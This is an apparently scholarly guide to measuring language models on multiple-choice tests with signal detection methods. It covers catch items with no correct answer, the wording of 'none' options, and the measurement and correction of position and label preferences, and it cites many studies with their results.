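The tester can also leave the answerable item intact and make the catch item by replacing the correct answer with a new wrong one. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question has four wrong answers. The answerable version lists the correct answer and three of the wrong ones, and the catch version lists all four. Both versions also include "I abstain from answering", and the options are in random order. If the fourth wrong answer is less plausible than the others,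 catch items will be a little easier to reject, so it's safer to vary which wrong answer the answerable version leaves out.

A language model that answers each question in a separate call, with no examples in the prompt, can't learn during the test that short lists lack a correct answer. Such leaks matter more when the prompt includes worked examples or the model has trained on similar items.

If "none" appears only in the instructions, it has no letter or position in the list, so a language model's preference for a letter or position can't directly make it choose "none". But the reply is then a word instead of a letter, and a tester who reads next-token probabilities has to account for that. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes both formats. One prints a none option, and the other lists three options and tells the model to write "none" if the correct answer is missing.

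### Related and unrelated wrong answers

In the first three constructions, the remaining options are wrong answers that somebody wrote for that question, so they should be about as tempting as the wrong answers on answerable items. Unrelated options are much less tempting. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), a test for systems that read both images and text, treats the two cases as separate tasks. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) applies the same distinction to questions about sound recordings. Most systems struggled when only the correct answer was missing but did much better when all the options were of the wrong kind. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, rejected 83.6% of unrelated option sets for questions about animal sounds. A system can reject "happy" as the name of an animal without listening to the recording.

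*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) found a similar gap in three decision models, commercial systems that return a probability for each choice in a list instead of writing text. Munot removed every correct choice and added "none of the above". When the other choices were drawn at random from other questions, the systems chose "none of the above" on 93% to 100% of lists. On HotpotQA, where the task is to find the passages that support an answer, they chose it on every list of random passages but on only 79% to 88% of lists made of the question's own wrong passages.

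The rate was far lower on ECtHR, a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which the task is to pick the articles a state violated. On cases with no violation, the three systems chose none on 7%, 17% and 37% of lists. Someone had alleged a violation in each of these cases, so several articles would look relevant. But Munot didn't test random options on ECtHR, and legal judgement may be harder than matching passages to questions. HotpotQA gives the fairer comparison because only the wrong options changed.

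Unrelated options can also cause refusals. One of the three systems, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, returned no probabilities for 14,420 of 31,435 lists of random choices.

In the detection model, the zero point is the average evidence for a wrong option, so it is lower on catch items if their wrong options are easier to reject. Suppose a language model has a criterion of 1 for each of four options. If the wrong options on catch items are as tempting as those on answerable items, the model chooses none of them on about 50% of catch items. If their average evidence is one standard deviation lower, it chooses none of them on about 91%, although its criteria haven't changed. An analyst who overlooked the difference would estimate each criterion as 2. If the model's true sensitivity were 2, the analyst would then use its hit rate to estimate a sensitivity of about 2.8, and would think the model more cautious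 and more knowledgeable than it is.

Catch items should therefore use wrong answers that are as hard to reject as those on the answerable items. The level of difficulty is a separate choice. Easy wrong answers produce so few false answers that the tester learns little about bias between positions, while very hard ones are more likely to be arguably correct. A few items with unrelated options are still useful for checking that the language model understands the none option.

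### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so this new option was right only where the original last option had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities that the language models gave to the new option matched how often it was right much less well than before. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing the model 20 worked examples didn't help. The same letter had caused no such trouble when it stood for an ordinary answer, so a bias against the last position can't explain the result.

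A language model might fail on a catch item because it never knew the answer and so couldn't notice that it was missing. To reduce this problem, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only questions that a language model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". On the MMLU questions, with no examples in the prompt, LLaMA 3 70B chose this option 22.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%. In another version, they replaced the correct answer with meaningless symbols and told the models that they could respond "no answer". GPT-4o did so on 59.5% of questions, while LLaMA 3 70B struggled to follow the instruction.

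Wang and colleagues suggest that language models pick the option that seems least wrong, without judging whether it is right. In the detection model, a responder with very low criteria behaves the same way.

In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave language models simple addition questions with two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option. They counted a reply as correct if it pointed out the problem, declined to choose, or gave the true sum. They used three prompts, one with a hint that the answer might be missing, one with no hint, and one with an order to choose exactly one option. The first column below shows accuracy when one of the two options was correct.

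| Language model | One correct option | Hint | No hint | Ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 88.1% | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.6% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 88.8% |

These were sums of at most three-digit numbers, so ignorance can hardly explain most of the failures. Neither the prompts with no hint nor those with the order gave permission to decline, so a responder that picks a wrong sum may be doing as it was told. Training also seems to matter, since Qwen-Math-7B scored 96.5% on the additions and a version of it trained to follow instructions scored 8%. People also differ in how they respond to such questions. In a quiz with three impossible additions among 30 questions, 14 of 50 participants flagged none of them.

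These catch items gave the models no clear way to decline, so they measured obedience together with bias. In a test meant for signal detection analysis, every item should include a clear statement that "none" is an allowed answer.

### Newer results, with and without the answer present

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on MMLU questions in three forms. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 performed best when the correct answer was replaced, but its accuracy still fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 20.6%.

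A language model that ignores the none option should find the third form slightly easier than the original, because it has one fewer wrong answer. Blind guessing among the three remaining answers succeeds 33% of the time instead of 25%. Average accuracy still fell by about six points, probably because the language models sometimes chose none when the correct answer was listed. The much larger drop on catch items suggests that they had a stronger tendency to choose a listed answer.

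This tendency isn't universal. In *MindEdit-Bench*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models that can read images how moving an object would change what is visible from another viewpoint. "None of the above" was the right answer to 14.2% of these questions. SenseNova-SI-1.1-Qwen3-VL-8B chose it 95.1% of the time, InternVL3-8B chose it 88.3% of the time, and RoboBrain2.5-8B never chose it. The first two models each scored 12.4% on the task, slightly less than the 14.2% they would have scored by always choosing "None of the above".

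Choosing "none" at about the right overall rate doesn't show that a language model chooses it on the right questions. GPT-5.4 chose it 11.3% of the time, close to the true frequency, yet answered only 17.2% of the questions correctly. To separate bias from sensitivity, a tester needs to know how often the model chose "none" when it was correct and how often when it wasn't.

Wilcox and colleagues report this for eight recent language models, each of which saw both versions of every question three times.

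| Language model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Most of Astra's large lead over Terra in the right-hand column comes from how readily each model abstains, as the middle column shows, rather than from how well it notices a missing answer. Removing the answer raised abstention by only about five points on average, and after correcting for eight comparisons, the rise was statistically reliable only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

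The published rates also imply that Astra was right on about 34% of the answerable items and wrong on about 3%. On catch items it gave a wrong answer 26% of the time. Removing the correct answer therefore increased wrong answers much more than abstentions.

Recent language models reject incomplete lists more often on mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and told the models they could reply "ABSTAIN". The false-answer rate was 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 11.6% for GPT-5, 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5-mini's rate was 14.4% on these questions and 46.5% on a smaller set of MMLU questions from many subjects. Tam and colleagues also found the smallest drops in mathematics. A language model can work out a sum first and then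 see that the result isn't listed, whereas a question about business ethics may require comparing the options with one another.

Kim and Jung's rates can't by themselves separate sensitivity from bias, because they let models abstain only on catch items. The prompt for answerable items required a choice, so there is no false-abstention rate to compare with the false-answer rate.

### How to word the none option

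The detection model applies when "none" means that no listed answer is correct, not that the responder is unsure. Wilcox and colleagues used the wording "I abstain from answering", which can mean either. This ambiguity may partly explain why several language models chose that option so often when the correct answer was listed, although the questions were also specialised and hard.

Kim and Jung compared three instructions to language models, all with the same scoring rule of 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The first was only to maximise the expected score, the second was to abstain if unsure, and the third was to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows false-answer rates on questions that each model had answered correctly in all three attempts when the correct answer was listed.

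| Language model | Maximise the score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

The third instruction worked best for all six language models compared. This may be because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, in which case permission to abstain when unsure makes no difference.

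Smaller changes in wording also affect how often models choose the catch option. When Tam and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", LLaMA 8B chose it 32.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% for "Answer not found". For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 47.6% and 37.6%. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 chose a final "None of the above" on 32.3% of five-option arithmetic problems where that option was always correct, and "Something else" on 16.7%. With 11 options, its accuracy was about equally poor with either phrase. The questions and the missing answers were the same under each wording, so these differences can't come from knowledge of the subject. A tester should use one phrase throughout the test and repeat part of the test with another.

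### Rewards, examples and the share of catch items

Kim and Jung also varied the penalty for a wrong answer between −0.5, −1 and −2, but the false-answer rate hardly changed. For GPT-5-mini, it was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%. With 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, a responder trying to maximise its score should answer whenever its best option has more than an 11%, 20% or 33% chance of being right, respectively. Raising the penalty from −0.5 to −2 should therefore change its response only on items where that chance is between 11% and 33%. The language models may not have taken the penalty into account, or they may have given their wrong answers such high probabilities that few items fell in that range. A much larger penalty would distinguish these explanations better.

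This scoring rule doesn't suit the detection model well, because the model's decision rule is the best one only if all errors are penalized equally. A tester can meet that condition by giving one point for the correct option on an answerable item, one point for "none" on a catch item, and nothing for any error.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change bias. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on ordinary questions, which had one suitable option, and on questions with none. Adding examples with unusual answers, such as "no option is suitable", raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the questions with no suitable option from 4.7% to 63.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 55.3% to 50.7%. In another condition, where the prompt suggested an answer label, GPT-3.5-turbo got every question with no suitable option right, but its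 accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62.0% to 11.3%. Ling and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from examples may come from a shift in bias rather than better performance. GPT-4o is a partial exception, since examples improved its accuracy on both kinds of question. Any examples needed to show the format should include both kinds of item in the proportions used in the test.

During an experiment, human observers can learn how common catch trials are and adjust their criteria. A language model that sees each question in a separate call can't do this unless the prompt states the share of catch items or contains examples. Its criteria will reflect its training, where a listed answer is usually correct. The tester can therefore choose the share for statistical reasons.

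That choice still affects the total score. In the arithmetic experiment with GPT-3.5, accuracy was 74.3% when "None of the above" was the correct answer to a fifth of the problems and 32.3% when it was the correct answer to all of them, so total scores from tests with different shares of catch items are not comparable.

In a four-option test with equal numbers of the five kinds of item, a fifth are catch items, but including more can be useful because false answers may be rare. If a language model has a false-answer rate of 10%, 200 catch items produce only about 20 false answers, or an average of five per position. Chance alone could easily produce eight in one position and three in another. Showing the same question with its options in several orders adds responses, but they aren't independent, so Wilcox and colleagues resampled whole questions when they estimated the uncertainty of their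 results.

Stating in the prompt what share of the questions have no correct answer listed gives every language model the same information and lets the tester compare each one's criteria with the best criteria for that share. It also warns the language model that such questions exist, which ordinary users rarely do. A tester who wants to know how a language model treats faulty questions in normal use should leave the share out.

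### Checking that no remaining option is right

Deleting the listed answer makes a catch item only if every remaining option is wrong. Kim and Jung give the example of a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots, where the listed answer for the ratio of toucans to parrots is 1:4. Another option, 15:60, is the same ratio. If the tester deletes 1:4 and a language model chooses 15:60, the model has answered correctly, but the test would count its answer as wrong.

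They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to look for such problems in 1,237 mathematics questions, then reviewed the flagged questions themselves. They dropped 119: 72 had another defensible option and 47 had a doubtful answer key. A wrong key causes the same problem, because deleting the answer marked correct can leave the actual correct answer in the list. In the set covering many subjects, they dropped 60 of 400 questions.

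The screening lowered GPT-5's false-answer rate from 17.5% to 11.6%. The 119 dropped questions made up less than a tenth of the set but, judging by these rates, had produced about 40% of GPT-5's false answers. Faulty items distort the results more as language models improve, because genuine false answers become rarer while the faulty items remain. In the detection model, faulty items make the criteria look lower than they are.

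Some questions are unsuitable even if their answer key is correct. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and the other options are earlier stages of development. If "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable reply. They therefore excluded questions whose options form a sequence or scale, and kept those with an exact, checkable answer. They used GPT-4o to apply these rules to the whole benchmark. On a sample of 200 questions, its decisions matched human judgement 72.4% of the time, so the screening needs checking.

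It helps to check each wrong option separately. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* uses a screening prompt that gives the intended answer and asks whether any other candidate is also fully correct, not just related or partly true. Wilcox and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping a wrong answer only if the source paper contradicted it under the conditions stated in the question. They dropped answers that the paper merely didn't mention. Language models also did this checking, and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

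Screeners should finish before they see the test results. If they look for defects only in the items that the language model answered, they will remove false answers but keep equally faulty items on which it chose none, which makes the false-answer rate too low. A screening model from the same family as the tested model may also share its mistakes.

### Does a none option only test an unfamiliar format?

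One objection is that these experiments measure how well a language model handles an unusual format rather than its knowledge. Tam and colleagues found that only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, about 2.5%, already included a "none" option. The format is also harder for people. Tam and colleagues cite a study of students in which average scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. Specialists in educational testing disagree about whether to use the format, partly because a student can reach "none" by ruling out the other options without knowing the right answer. Miguel García-Pérez, one of the psychologists behind the indecision model, published a defence of the format in 1993.

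Training results give the objection some support. Tam and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on questions that included "none" options, using its own right and wrong replies as examples. Its accuracy when "none" was the right answer rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, though it is unlikely to have learned many new facts from its own replies. But its accuracy when "none" was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so at least part of the improvement came from choosing "none" more readily.

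There is also evidence that the format is only part of the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took questions that language models had answered correctly in every option order, then presented each option separately, without a "none" option, and asked whether it was correct. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct answers but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones. Both models accepted wrong answers even when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Kim and Jung also found high rates of abstention in mathematics, which shows that recent language models can decline to answer when allowed to.

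The objection is a good reason not to treat accuracy on catch items as a measure of knowledge. It is a weaker objection to using them to estimate criteria, because a criterion describes how readily a responder chooses an answer in a particular format, and we should expect it to change with the format. The estimates do depend on the detection model's assumption that the language model chooses "None of the above" when no option has enough evidence. If the language model treats it as just another lettered option, the estimated criteria will be misleading.

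Two checks can help detect this. The tester can move the none option through the list, as *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) did with one language model that answers questions about videos, and see whether the rate of choosing it changes. The tester can also give the same answerable items without a none option. If the none option only adds a way to decline, the model's preferences among the ordinary options should stay the same.

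## Measuring a language model's preference for positions and labels

The detection model gives each listed option its own criterion, so a tester needs to know whether a language model picks some options more readily than others. The language model may have a position preference, which is a tendency to choose a particular place in the list, such as the last. If the options are labelled, it may also have a label preference, which is a tendency to choose a particular symbol, such as "D", whatever text is beside it.

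### Why one fixed order can't separate "D" from "last"

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. On 50 four-option questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The right answers were probably spread about evenly, so the system seems to have favoured D. But D was always the last option, so these counts can't show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

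Moving the option texts while the labels stay in order shows whether the language model's answer follows the texts. It doesn't distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last position, because D is last in every version. To distinguish them, the tester also has to move the labels. The four prompts below move both the texts and the labels for the question about the chemical symbol for gold.

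| Place | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Ag | C. Au | D. Fe | B. Cu |
| Second | B. Au | D. Ag | C. Cu | A. Fe |
| Third | C. Fe | A. Cu | B. Ag | D. Au |
| Fourth | D. Cu | B. Fe | A. Au | C. Ag |

Each answer text appears once in every position and once with every letter, and each letter appears once in every position. A responder that always picks the letter D therefore chooses the fourth, second, first and third positions in turn, while a responder that always picks the last position answers D, B, A and C. A responder that answers correctly picks Au each time. Over many questions, the tester can count choices by position and by letter separately.

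Scrambled letters are unusual, though, and may lower accuracy. The tester can also remove the labels and ask for the text of the chosen option. Any remaining tendency to choose options in a particular place is then a position preference. However, removing the labels changes both the list the language model reads and the way it has to answer.

### The first large study

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 language models on three benchmarks. In one experiment they moved every right answer on MMLU to the same position. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with the right answers all at A and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher than LLaMA-30B in the original order, at 67.2%, but lower when the right answers were all at A, at 65.3%.

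They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for questions whose right answer was A, B, C and D. They then changed the option labels shown to GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Labels | Spread on MMLU (points) | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

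Shuffling the letters so that each could appear in any position hardly reduced the spread between letters, while removing the letters almost eliminated the spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the imbalance came mainly from a preference for particular labels. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order didn't help, and asking it to reason first reduced the spread only to 4.5 points.

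The result varied between language models. Without labels, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced position preference, and the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly for two Llama 2 models. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers determined each model's answer. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the downloadable language models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from this change in method.

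### How PriDe estimates a preference and divides it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of a letter as the product of two parts:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(text beside letter i)

The prior is how much the language model favours the letter before considering the text, and the belief is how strongly it thinks the text is right. PriDe assumes that neither part depends on the order of the options. It then works as follows:

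1. Take a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and ask each one in four orders, moving every text along by one place each time.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four orders. Every text has stood beside every letter once, so the beliefs contribute the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages comes from the prior.
3. Turn the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives the prior for that question. Average the priors over all the sampled questions.
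4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the largest result.

Suppose a language model's belief is 0.6 for option X and 0.4 for option Y, and its prior is 0.7 for label A and 0.3 for label B. When X is labeled A, the probability of A is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78. When Y is labeled A, it is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 0.61. The language model answers A in both orders. Averaging the logarithms of each label's probability over the two orders, then normalizing, gives back the prior of 0.7 and 0.3. In the second order, dividing each label's probability by its prior gives 0.61/0.7 = 0.87 for Y and 0.39/0.3 = 1.30 for X, so the corrected answer is X.

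The method does not require knowing the right answers. The prior combines label and position preferences because A is always first, and Zheng and colleagues chose not to separate the two. They found that a prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

On a log scale, PriDe describes a responder that adds its belief in each option to its preference for that option and chooses the option with the largest sum. DeCarlo's detection model for forced choice uses the same rule.

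### Base rates of the answer letters

A more direct way to measure a preference is to give the language model nothing else to base its answer on. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, wrote a prompt with no question in which every option was the word "choice". They measured the probability of each letter in all 24 orders of the labels. All five language models they tested strongly favoured A wherever it appeared, which is clear evidence of a label preference. The prompt works like a catch trial without a "none" response, so it can show differences between criteria but not their overall level.

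For GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, accuracy on real questions followed these base rates closely. GPT-2 got nearly every MMLU question right when the answer was A and nearly all the rest wrong. The two Llama models showed no significant link between base rates and accuracy, so a preference among empty options doesn't always affect answers to real questions.

Moore and colleagues then made four versions of MMLU, each with one letter that was never correct, and scored each language model by its lowest accuracy across the four. A responder that always answers A scores 0%, because it gets every question wrong in the version where A is never correct. Mistral fell from 39.3% on ordinary MMLU to 27.3% on this score, while Llama 3 fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%. A strong preference for one letter lowers the score, but the score doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

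They also tried to avoid the effect of the letters' base rates by putting each letter into the prompt in turn and comparing the probability that the next word was "best". Label preferences persisted, and only Llama 3 beat chance on the stricter score. Letters can therefore affect the result even when the language model doesn't have to produce one.

### Preferences in newer language models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on newer models, again moving the right answers. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy on MMLU as the right answer moved from A to D.

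| Language model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger language models were generally steadier, and reasoning before answering usually narrowed the gap, though GPT-5.2 did worst when given worked examples of reasoning. The gaps were often wider in languages other than English. When prompted to reason first, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that language models trained to reason at length are almost immune, but the only such models they tested on multiple-choice questions were two DeepSeek models.

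A large preference can produce a small gap, because bias has little effect when the evidence for the right answer is strong. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba studied four commercial language models and could detect a position preference only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a preference to show.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, weakened the evidence about which option was correct by hiding the question. Language models saw only the four options from each item in a Ukrainian examination for judges. Ovcharov had already removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128 items.

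| Language model | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% |

DeepSeek V4 chose B on 59% of these items, although its accuracy on MMLU varied by at most about 8 points depending on the position of the right answer. The two tests differ in language and subject, but the contrast is consistent with a preference that matters mainly when evidence is weak. The even choices of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to interpret. Both models got about half of the items right without seeing the question, so they had evidence from the option texts, which could have hidden a preference.

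Ovcharov separated position preference from knowledge of the content by putting the right answer to 400 of the items in each of the four positions in turn. If a language model ignores the texts, its accuracy with the answer in a given position is the rate at which it chooses that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 showed a severe preference, scoring 12% with the answer in the first position and 65% with it in the last. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also responding to the content.

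It is less clear whether current models prefer positions or labels. When Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits, Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first position about 9% of the time. It chose the last position 42% of the time with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic letters and 31% with digits. Ovcharov calls the preference "positional first and token-dependent second". Zheng and colleagues found the opposite for older language models. However, the new symbols kept their usual order, so a preference for the last symbol in a series would look the same as a preference for the last position. Shuffling the symbols would distinguish the two preferences.

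*GYROval* (2026) cites another study in which 43 language models favoured "A" even when the options were in random order. If the letters stayed in order, that result doesn't distinguish a preference for the label "A" from a preference for the first position either.

### Letter counts also mix sensitivity and bias

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that measuring bias by counting how often a language model chooses each letter mixes two quantities. Suppose a tester asks each question in four orders, so that every text appears once beside every letter. If the language model picks the same text each time, its four answers fall once on each letter. The totals can therefore be uneven only if, on some questions, the model picks a different text when the order changes.

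The standard deviation of the letter shares therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes with the order of the options. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

One language model might flip on 20% of questions and choose A on 40% of its answers to them, with the rest spread evenly. Another might flip on only 5% but choose A on 85% of its answers to those. Both would choose A 28% of the time overall, even though the first is uncertain more often and the second leans more strongly toward A when it is uncertain.

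Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 downloadable language models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly because a language model that is nearly always right can rarely flip. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was low enough for that limit not to apply. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33), and it was usually towards the letters that PriDe's prior favoured.

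The flip rate is therefore closer to a measure of sensitivity and the skew is closer to a measure of bias, though both factors affect each measure. If a language model's letter counts become more even after further training, it may be answering more questions correctly with no change in its bias.

### NonsenseQA and patterns in the worked examples

Language models can also pick up a preference from the prompt. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test called NonsenseQA to measure this. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of 5 to 20 random words, with four options of 1 to 6 random words each. They marked one option as correct at random. The questions contain no clues to the answers, so accuracy should be close to 25%.

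The prompt also contained five similar questions with their answers, as examples. Nowak and colleagues moved the right answer to A in every question and example, then repeated the test for B, C and D. They tested 13 open language models this way. A model could score well by choosing the position that was correct in all the examples. The table shows average accuracy for six of the models, first with lettered options and a letter as the answer, then under a protocol without letters.

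| Language model | Letters | Unlabelled options, full-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

With letters, all 13 models averaged between 40% and 95%. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but still scored far above chance, and Gemma-3-27B used them less consistently. Following the examples is a reasonable strategy when a question makes no sense, so these scores show how strongly a pattern can influence a model's answers when there is no other evidence, rather than a fixed preference for any letter.

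Nowak and colleagues write that accuracy was around 25% when the correct answers stayed in their original random positions, which suggests that the repeated answer caused nearly all of the excess. Their detailed results seem to contradict this, with original-order accuracies between 34% and 99%. But the averages in those results are correct only if they cover four runs, and the original order plus four moved versions would make five. The column for the original order probably contains results from one of the moved versions by mistake.

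The alternative protocol puts the same dash in front of every option and asks the language model to repeat the text of its chosen option exactly. A second, small language model then finds the listed option closest in meaning to the reply. Average accuracy on NonsenseQA fell to between 27% and 54%. Nowak and colleagues also tried each change alone and found that asking for the full text made more difference than removing the letters. This supports the suspicion that how the model had to answer contributed to the result Zheng and colleagues got without labels.

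The pattern in the examples affects real questions too. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with lettered options in their original order. When the right answer was in the same position in every question and example, its accuracy reached 94.4%. Under the unlabelled protocol, its accuracy stayed between 72.7% and 75.2%.

Across five real benchmarks, the protocol typically cut the variance in accuracy between placements to a third. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it reduced the variance by almost nothing on average, and GPT-OSS-20B's mean accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.8%. The protocol also doesn't remove position preference, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge. A tester who needs worked examples should spread the correct answers in those examples evenly over the positions, whichever format the test uses.

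### A preference created by one line of the prompt

In September 2026, Li, Qiu and Xu described a much simpler cause in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*. Some testers end the prompt with "Let me think step by step." but then read the probabilities of the answer letters before the model has written any reasoning. The researchers compared this method with the ordinary prompt on ScienceQA, a science test with two to five options per question, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text.

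With the options in five random orders, the model chose the first option 51.7% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 93.5% of the time with the extra line. The right answer was first on 40% of items, because many questions had only two options. With the options in their original order, the extra line reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 45.5%.

When the researchers let Qwen2.5-VL-7B write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy recovered to 75.2% and it chose the first option only 42% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the point where the tester had read the letters. The classifier found the right answer 78.9% of the time, so the internal state still contained information about which answer was right.

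The effect depended on the system, the benchmark and the wording. Ending the prompt with "Reasoning:" raised first-option choices only to 56%. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost just 3 points of accuracy from the longer line on questions with images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6 points on another benchmark, MMBench. The first option was always A, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. But it shows that a tester can create an extreme preference by reading the answer at the wrong moment.

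### Comparing the corrections

The corrections differ in how many times the tester must run the language model and in which preferences they address.

| Correction | Runs per four-option question | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | 24 | Letter and place separately |
| Average over four rotated orders | 4 | Letter and place separately |
| Combine one order with its reverse | 2 | Any preference shared by mirrored places |
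| Majority vote over three orders | 3 | How close the vote was, and some text–place pairings |
| PriDe, with 5% of questions in four orders | about 1.15 | Preferences that vary from question to question |
| Unlabelled options with full-text answers | 1, plus matching | Position preference |

Averaging and PriDe need the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, which is costly. *GYROval* argues that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a system returns only text. Nowak and colleagues' protocol also needs only text, and it added about 3% to the running time in their test, but it addresses bias toward labels, not positions.

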